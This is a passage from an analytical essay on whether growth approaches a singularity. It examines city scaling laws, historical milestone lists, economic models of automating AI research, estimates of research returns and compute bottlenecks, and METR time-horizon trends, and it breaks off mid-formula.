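With β below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs everything and the city levels off along an S-curve. With β equal to 1, growth is exponential. With β above 1, a bigger city has more to spend per person, so if it can cover its upkeep at the start, upkeep takes a falling share of the budget from then on. The equation then approaches dN/dt = kN^(1+B), with B = β − 1. An exponent of 1.2 therefore means a feedback exponent of 0.2, and a city that starts with N people reaches infinity after roughly

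t = E / ((β − 1)Y₀N^(β−1)) years

Since resources are limited, Bettencourt and colleagues expect stagnation and collapse before that date, unless a major innovation starts a new cycle. The new cycle has less time before its own singularity because it begins with more people, and the time available, t, is proportional to N^(1−β), where N is the starting population. With β at 1.2, doubling the starting population multiplies t by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so halving t takes a 32-fold increase in population.

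They roughly estimate that a cycle lasts 50 years in a city of a million people. The estimate takes E/R to be about 20 years, the time a person needs to reach productive maturity, and it matches an exponent of about 1.1. With an exponent of 1.2, the same formula gives only about six years. American wages and patents have exponents on either side of 1.2, so the length of a cycle depends heavily on which better represents a city's resources.

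Restarting the equation at the city's present size does not move the singularity if Y₀, E and R stay the same, because the equation depends only on present size and not on the city's past. Suppose the singularity is 50 years away. The population doubles in the first six and a half years, which leaves 43.5 years, or 87 percent of 50, without any innovation. To gain time, an innovation has to raise E/Y₀, which means slower growth at any given size. If it raises E/Y₀ by 10 percent just as the population doubles, the new singularity is 48 years away from then, slightly less than the original 50. If it raises E/Y₀ by 20 percent, the new singularity is 52 years away and the cycles get longer. Bettencourt and colleagues write that the time between cycles necessarily falls as population grows, but this is true only if each innovation changes the constants fairly little.

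Their main historical evidence is New York, whose population grew in bouts of acceleration separated by brief slowdowns, and the later bouts were shorter. The timing fits an exponent of 1.09, which means that doubling the population shortens a cycle by only 6 percent. But New York is a single case, and the other exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same date, which doesn't show how one city's resources change as it grows.

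Even if the city model is right, it only gives the rate at which innovations would have to arrive for growth to continue. It doesn't explain what would produce them. Expecting ever faster innovation because cities need it assumes that cities will get what they need. The shrinking time between required innovations is just as good a reason to expect collapse. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* builds on the model to ask whether civilizations that grow this way burn out, which might explain why nobody has detected aliens.

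### From the Milky Way to the Internet

Kurzweil uses acceleration to forecast the future. In a 2006 article for The Futurist, he described the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly alters human life. One of his best-known graphs, "Countdown to Singularity", shows the time from each turning point in evolution and technology to the next. The points lie close to a straight line that heads towards zero.

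Theodore Modis, a physicist who became one of Kurzweil's critics, supplied the data for one version. Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that he pooled timelines from various sources, collected 302 events and looked for clusters, which gave him 28 "canonical milestones" from the big bang to the Internet. Six billion years separate the origin of the Milky Way from the origin of life on Earth. About 6,000 years separate farming from writing, and 45 years separate nuclear energy from the Internet.

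The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list of 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He found that each phase was, on average, shorter than the one before by a factor of 2.67. As with Solomonoff's machines, a constant ratio is enough to produce an end date. If one phase lasts L years, all the later ones together last L/2.67 + L/2.67² + … = L/1.67, or about 0.6L. Panov's calculation, first presented in November 2003, put the end of the series in 2004.

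Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted curves to both lists. He turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years counts as 0.01 milestones a year. For Modis's list, the best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. For Panov's list it was almost the same, with 1.886 in place of 2.054 and a singularity in 2027. Both curves account for more than 99.8 percent of the variation. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, and in one sense it is, because the rate roughly doubles with every milestone. But the milestones also come closer together, so in calendar time the rate follows a hyperbola.

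In Korotayev's first formula, each milestone arrives about halfway between the previous one and 2029. Starting from the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995, the formula puts the next milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A sympathetic reader could count the breakthrough of neural networks in image recognition and the language model GPT-3 as the first two. But the method has no rule for deciding whether either of them matters as much as farming did.

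*The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* surveys the debate about Kurzweil's forecast and cites a 2011 paper by Magee and Devezas whose title contains the question of how many singularities are near. A milestone curve implies only one, because its infinitely many milestones all come before a single date.

### What the lists measure

Modis measures the change that a milestone brings by dividing its importance by the time until the next one. Because he assumes that all milestones are about equally important, the growth of "change" is only another way of describing the shrinking gaps between them, and the result depends on which events are on the list. Modis admits that his sources were uneven. One timeline came without dates, which he added himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

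Modis also asks whether there has been any acceleration at all. Someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the Internet, and he wonders whether anyone will have heard of either in a thousand years. He thinks the apparent acceleration could arise simply because people remember recent events in finer detail.

A simple example supports him. Suppose a historian in 1900 lists one great event from 10 years earlier, one from 20, one from 40, one from 80 and so on. Each gap between events is half the age of the earlier event, so the rate of events per year is exactly 2/(1900 − t). This is a hyperbola with a singularity in 1900, and its numerator is nearly the same as Korotayev's. A historian who made the same kind of list in 2000 would find a singularity in 2000.

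The curve's good fit over billions of years does little to support the predicted date of the singularity. Moving that date by 30 years has no visible effect on how well the curve fits events as old as the dinosaurs, so the last few entries on a list determine the result. In Panov's list, these include the end of Communism, which has to count as a step of the same rank as the Cambrian explosion.

A real deadline should stay roughly where it is when later writers draw up new lists, while one created by memory should move forward with them. The earliest attempt Korotayev knows of is by the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used human history alone. His two calculations gave 1921 and 2025, so he can be cited for either view.

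Korotayev himself had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov had chosen and dated their events. He changed his mind because their two curves are nearly identical, even though neither knew of the other's list, they used no source in common, and their entries for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago hardly match.

This is a good reply to the suspicion that one author picked events to fit a curve, but a weaker one to the objection about memory, because both authors were looking back from about the year 2000 and would share the same bias. Bias can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Jurassic had no inventions like the printing press for us to forget, and the human population really did grow faster and faster for thousands of years.

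Korotayev also reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin that gives the human part of Panov's list a firmer basis. Between one milestone and the next, world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, and the time between milestones shrank by about the same factor. This would happen if population followed a B = 1 hyperbola and a milestone came each time population had grown by that factor. But then the milestones are points on a smooth curve, and none has to be a break in trend. The series should also have stopped accelerating when population growth did.

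Korotayev draws roughly that conclusion. He sees the dates in the late 2020s as a sign of an inflection point after which change slows, and thinks the slowdown began in the 1970s. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) instead takes the extrapolation literally and expects a crucial turning point for civilization around the middle of the century.

### S-curves made of S-curves

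Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limits, but argues that another then takes over. Computing power, for example, kept growing as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to integrated circuits. This is a fair point against predicting the end of a trend from the limits of one technology. But each new technology in this history continued the existing trend, so the history is poor evidence for a series of breaks in it.

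Modis replies that the small S-curves may add up to a large one, which also levels off. His examples are the stable chemical elements, discovered in four phases over three centuries, and Italian railways, which spread in three waves. In his model, the small curves last longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end. He estimates that if a company's products change three times as often as they used to, the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

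In Modis's model, shrinking intervals can be a sign that growth is nearly over. Unlike in Kurzweil's picture, the late steps are small as well as short. A list of dates can't distinguish between the two because it doesn't record how much each step added.

Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the amount of change per milestone, and used them to forecast the next five.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
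|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

Under the exponential fit, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and an infinite amount of change would follow within another year. That forecast has failed. The S-curve forecast is still open. In it, milestones keep coming but each takes longer to arrive than the one before, whereas the repetition premise assumes that they both continue and speed up. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire asks whether technological society as a whole will slow down as single technologies do. In a 2013 paper that Korotayev quotes, LePoire suggested that three more great phases might follow those of life, humans and technological civilization.

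S-curves have a poor forecasting record too, including in Modis's own work. The one he fits to world population since 1900 levels off at roughly 9 billion people, while the one he fits to population since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion. He also argued in 2012 that the number of transistors on a processor had less than eightfold growth left, and expected Intel's next large chip to support this. That chip had 3.1 billion transistors. Ten years later Apple was selling a processor with 114 billion, about 37 times as many. Modis may well be right that all growth levels off eventually, but his curves haven't reliably predicted when.

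### New things from old combinations

None of these lists explains why milestones should come faster. *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) proposes that new things arise from combinations of existing ones. With M items there are 2^M − 1 possible combinations, so 10 items give 1,023 and 20 give more than a million. If a fixed share of these combinations succeeds each year, M grows explosively.

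M is nevertheless finite at every date, as in Ord's models with steps of fixed length. A singularity appears only when the modeller shrinks the steps to zero and uses a smooth equation instead. Bellina and colleagues therefore argue that such singularities come from treating discrete processes as continuous. They also disagree with those who read the singularity's date as a warning that growth will slow. Growth slows because of limits such as scarce resources, and the simple models include no limits, so the date they give is unrelated to when growth will slow.

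For milestones, the authors assume that larger combinations are less likely to succeed. Each milestone then multiplies the rate by a constant factor, which reproduces the hyperbola. This shows that combination could explain the pattern, but it is a weak test of whether it does. The model's main parameter is supposed to be the share of possible combinations that succeed, which the authors estimate at 67 percent for Modis's list. The preprint, *Physical modelling of global macrosystems evolution* (2024), put it at about one in ten billion, before the authors added a separate constant for the pace of events.

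Combining technologies doesn't always produce hyperbolic growth. Bellina and colleagues treat American patents as combinations of technology codes, the patent office's labels for classifying inventions. The number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes. But the number of codes grew linearly for much of the period, so patents grew only exponentially over time and the model has no singularity.

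When they fit the smooth version of their model to the milestone lists, the singularity falls in 2058 ± 18 years for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's. They count Modis's dates back from 2020, but he counted from 2000, so the first date should be about 2038. The two dates are then still 22 years apart, slightly more than the sum of their margins of error, so the two-year agreement that Korotayev found probably depended on how he fitted the curves.

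The paper then uses a discrete, step-by-step version of the model to forecast the next two milestones, in 2045 and 2065. Since the second date falls after 2058, it concludes that a singularity doesn't apply to the discrete model. But each step lasts until the next milestone, so the steps get shorter. Every step multiplies the rate by about 1.51, so the gaps are 45 years, then 30, 20, 13 and so on, adding up to about 133 years. If the calculation continues with the same parameter, the series still ends at a finite date, around 2103, or 2083 with Modis's dates corrected. Removing the singularity would require a minimum gap between milestones, which neither the lists nor the combinatorial model provides.

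## Whether automating AI research makes growth accelerate

Economists have a model of how AI research could make growth accelerate, while lists of milestones offer no such mechanism. Better AI software lets the same computers do more research, and the extra research improves the software further. Even if AI does all of the research, whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

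### The standard model

Most recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets the pace. In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same computer do twice as much work.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating one another's work or having to wait for one another's results. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.5.

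The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows. Dividing the equation by A gives A's percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, this rate halves every time A quadruples. If the number of researchers instead grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Ord sets the amount of research labour equal to CA, where C is the compute, or computing power, that runs the AI researchers. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the same machines can run. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

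dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the familiar equation dA/dt = kA^(1+B), with B = λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and B is 0.1. Each doubling of A takes 93 percent as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, A reaches infinity after about 15 months.

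With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and B is −0.1. Each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. But a thousandfold gain takes only 14 months, compared with 7.5 months in the accelerating case.

Whether growth accelerates depends on r, and how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.06 and β is 0.05, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 99.3 percent as long as the one before, and the curve takes about 145 times as long as the first doubling to reach infinity.

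Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the threshold in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first researcher works alone and needs two papers to double efficiency, which takes two months. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, efficiency becomes infinite at month 8. If every doubling takes three times as many, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

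Ord points out that an equation in which A is efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers grows while their ability stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since those researchers could also make their successors cleverer.

### More automation and faster acceleration

The ratio r = λ/β depends on how well researchers can work in parallel (λ) and how hard the research is (β), not on the share of research that AI does. Full automation matters because it makes research labour grow with A, so increases in A lead to further increases. But a company could go from automating half its research to automating all of it while r stayed at 0.8.

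Automation could still cause a large jump in speed. Suppose it multiplies research labour by 1,000, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5. Progress becomes about 16 times as fast, so if efficiency used to double every six months, it now doubles in less than 12 days. Each later doubling takes 7 percent longer, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in a little over five months, and the pace returns to its old level only after efficiency has risen about a trillionfold. Something else would probably limit growth first, and λ may well be lower when so many researchers work at once. But calling this case a "fizzle" is misleading, because there is one enormous break in trend before the long slowdown.

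In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden separate the initial jump in the speed of software progress from any later acceleration. They suppose that 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. If compute for experiments stays constant, they estimate that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The value of r then determines whether progress speeds up further or slows down.

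They put the chance of further acceleration at about 60 percent. They assume that software has a ceiling, between 6 and 16 factors of ten above its level at full automation, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. In their median case r starts at 1.2, so it drops below 1 and progress begins to slow after a sixth of the doublings that lead to the ceiling.

They give a roughly 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Much of this speedup comes from the initial jump. Their typical intelligence explosion is very fast but accelerates for only a small part of its course.

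### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In Eth and Davidson's rough example for algorithms in general, the median type of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, though they advise treating this figure with particular caution.

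Eth and Davidson put more weight on work by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Epoch's central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 if the amount of hardware is fixed.

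Forethought starts from the computer vision figure and adjusts it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training add to the gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
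| Returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is only slightly lower than the starting one because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Leaving out either of the two upward adjustments would put the result below 1. The paper allows for this by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Its 60 percent chance of acceleration is the share of that range above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it reflects a judgement about the range and is not an independent finding.

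*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on newer estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The paper's many authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, and one of them runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

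Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. Under the same equation, efficiency would become infinite two months later.

That timetable depends on an unusual value of λ. It assumes a λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.6 instead and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. So the evidence that progress would accelerate after full automation is better than the evidence for how quickly it would accelerate.

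A more serious problem is that compute grew quickly over the years the data cover. Chan and colleagues explain that some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger machines, or from ideas that work only on larger machines. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small ones when it uses little. If so, r would be lower with compute fixed than the historical figures suggest. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and counting them would raise r.

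### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that there is too little evidence to believe in an intelligence explosion. According to a summary by Riley Harris, Thorstad is addressing a strong version of the hypothesis, in which machines become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within years or even months.

Thorstad argues first that research gets harder. Engineers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but the same rate of progress took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

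This is good evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r roughly 5. Eth and Davidson get similar estimates of r from the price of computing, about 7 over the long run and 5 for recent graphics chips, though they suspect these are somewhat too high. If r were that high for software, a fully automated loop would accelerate strongly despite a large fall in research productivity.

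In the comments on Harris's summary, a defender of Thorstad's paper accepts that diminishing returns are not decisive. The paper presents them as one of several reasons for doubt. Thorstad's demand that proponents give an argument strong enough to overcome all of these reasons seems reasonable.

Thorstad also criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers for assuming that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this assumption by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this comparison shows at most that the assumption holds at one level of intelligence, while the argument works only if it holds at every level. Ord's warning about measurements over a limited range also applies to estimates of r.

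Another objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

This objection is stronger against an intelligence explosion than against a labour explosion. If efficiency grows a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, even if none is cleverer. But greater numbers may not make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli notes that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is false, the model overrates the value of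 extra copies and may also underrate the value of making each AI researcher more capable.

### The tasks that are left

Even a vast AI workforce could get stuck on the parts of research it can't do. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled this problem for the whole economy. In their model, people or machines carry out many tasks, and doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli applies their model to AI research.

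How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 for research tasks, meaning that they replace one another poorly. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour makes research at most

1/(1 − s)^2.56

times as productive as human researchers alone, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is about 6. It is about 370 if AI can do 90 percent of them, and more than 130,000 at 99 percent.

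If s, the share of research tasks done by AI, stops at 90 percent, research could become hundreds of times faster, but the acceleration would then end. Research output would approach a fixed limit while ideas kept getting harder to find, so growth would slow. An explosion requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Each time the share left to humans halves, the limit on research output rises almost sixfold, so fast enough automation could prevent the remaining human tasks from ever stopping the acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration can continue without limit even though AI never does all of the research.

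But automating more tasks isn't enough either. If compute is fixed and software gets no more efficient, AI has to spread the same effort over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore requires two returns to be above 1: the return on efficiency, which corresponds to r in the simple model, and a return that measures how quickly AI overcomes the human bottleneck.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them. The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency has been improving, because existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest.

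The high return on capability depends on the convenient assumption that the share of tasks left to humans falls by a constant percentage for each percentage gain in technology. If a few tasks prove far harder for AI than the rest, that assumption fails when it matters most, once only those tasks are left to humans. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no good data show which tasks will remain difficult.

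Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a similar bottleneck in the software itself. Suppose training a model has two steps that each make up half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's cost to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Progress might look explosive while AI is improving that step and then almost stop, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

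### Can research labour replace compute?

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If an idea isn't useful until someone has tested it in a large experiment, a million more researchers sharing the same machines will spend most of their time waiting for compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that the conditions for an explosion with fixed compute depend on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute.

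| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (labour can replace compute) | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's weight in research is greater than β |
| Below 1 (labour needs compute) | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

The earlier example of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 leads to an explosion in the first case. In the second case, it doesn't if labour has a weight of one half, because half of λ is 0.3, which is less than β. The third condition is so strict that, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

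The estimate of the elasticity uses figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In the first version of the model, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

The second version counts experiments instead of compute. As the best models get bigger, realistic tests of new ideas must too, so each large experiment costs more even though computing is cheaper. The elasticity is then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this version, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

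The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The second version therefore assumes a constant number of large experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

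The first version's results are also less robust than they look. With a different measure of the price of compute, the elasticity falls to 0.89, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in all their checks. Because 0.89 is below 1, the condition for an explosion changes from the easiest in the table to the hardest.

Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the compute objection. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. AI researchers could choose their experiments better, catch bugs before running them and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.

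The reply about efficiency doesn't work if researchers always have to test ideas near the largest scale. Better software then makes experiments and the newest models more efficient by the same factor, and companies use the gain to train more powerful models, so the number of large experiments stays the same. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size would help a great deal, but it would be a one-time gain, and Whitfill and Wu show that any fixed advantage leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. To sustain acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. That is possible, but the success with GPT-4 is weak evidence for it.

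Training time is a further obstacle because it sets a minimum generation time. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

### What the AI companies report

AI now does a large and quickly growing share of research and development at the leading AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, cited by Chan and colleagues, Anthropic estimated that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent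 for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

These reports are compatible. If AI could do 26 percent of research tasks and Tadepalli's elasticity is right, unlimited AI labour would make research at most 2.2 times as productive. This limit is rough, because a share of work isn't quite the same as a share of tasks, but it shows why a company could automate a great deal and notice little change in its overall pace. For the same reason, DeepMind's report is weak evidence about what would happen after full automation.

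A company's research could also speed up without a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If OpenAI's research gets faster, part of the reason may be that it is spending far more on AI labour, and it can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate.

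Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop more directly. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, and ask how much a one-point gain has to increase research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The answer depends on two other quantities:

- They take the return to research to be 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled.
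- They estimate from Epoch's data that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.

Together these imply that each additional point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

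The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

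The 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest models may well add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But the threshold for acceleration will rise if AI researchers use up the easier improvements first, because the return to research will then fall. If the return is 0.7 instead of 1, each point has to add about 22 percent.

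## What current AI and economic data show about the shape of the curve

If AI is speeding up its own development, AI capabilities should improve faster than their old trend. Several measures did bend upwards between 2024 and 2026, but the bend could come from a hyperbola, a single switch to a faster exponential, or the lower half of an S-curve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure that forecasters cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR finds it in four steps:

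1. People with the relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful ones take.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent.
4. METR plots the best models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale. The slope gives the doubling time.

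Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour at 50 percent reliability, and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. It then succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 67 percent of half-hour tasks and 33 percent of two-hour tasks. At 80 percent reliability, its horizon is only 15 minutes.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR pooled three sets of tasks because no single test is both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. The easiest set has 66 tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

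Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unlike real work because a computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased. These are good reasons to doubt that a one-hour horizon means an hour of ordinary office work, but they matter less for the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. It would change only if the percentage error varied with task length.

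### From seven months to 3.6

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the tasks in January and measured the newer models again. With the old figures kept for the earliest models, the doubling time was similar, at 196 days, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

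The tasks changed when the rate did. METR (2026) reported in a February progress report that the best models had nearly exhausted the revised set, whose longest tasks take people 16 hours, according to Ord. Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, so seven-month doublings would have brought it to only about 7 hours by November 2026.

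That fourfold gap is large, but so is the measurement error. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, a difference of more than a year of progress even at the new pace. Lee warns that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

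Not every benchmark shows acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds that time horizons doubled every 4.8 months, rising from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Its central estimates doubled every 3.8 months up to September 2024 and every 6.5 months after that. If anything, this suggests a slowdown, but the early estimates are too uncertain to establish one (GPT-4's horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 51 minutes). Epoch AI likewise found that a straight line best fitted its index of WeirdML results, while its other three measures sped up at around the time reasoning models arrived. WeirdML may differ because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under those limits.

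Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmark curves greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs, and that the gap is widening. The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support the first point, since they imply a 50 percent horizon of only two or three hours on the company's own research tasks in October 2026. Support for the second point depends on the success rate chosen. A rough version of METR's calculation shows the horizon doubling about every five months at 50 percent success, but growing very little at 80 percent, the level Naam uses.

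### A hyperbola that fitted too well

In 2025, after the release of GPT-5, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that METR's data already followed a hyperbola. The curve was

H = C/(t₁ − t)^q

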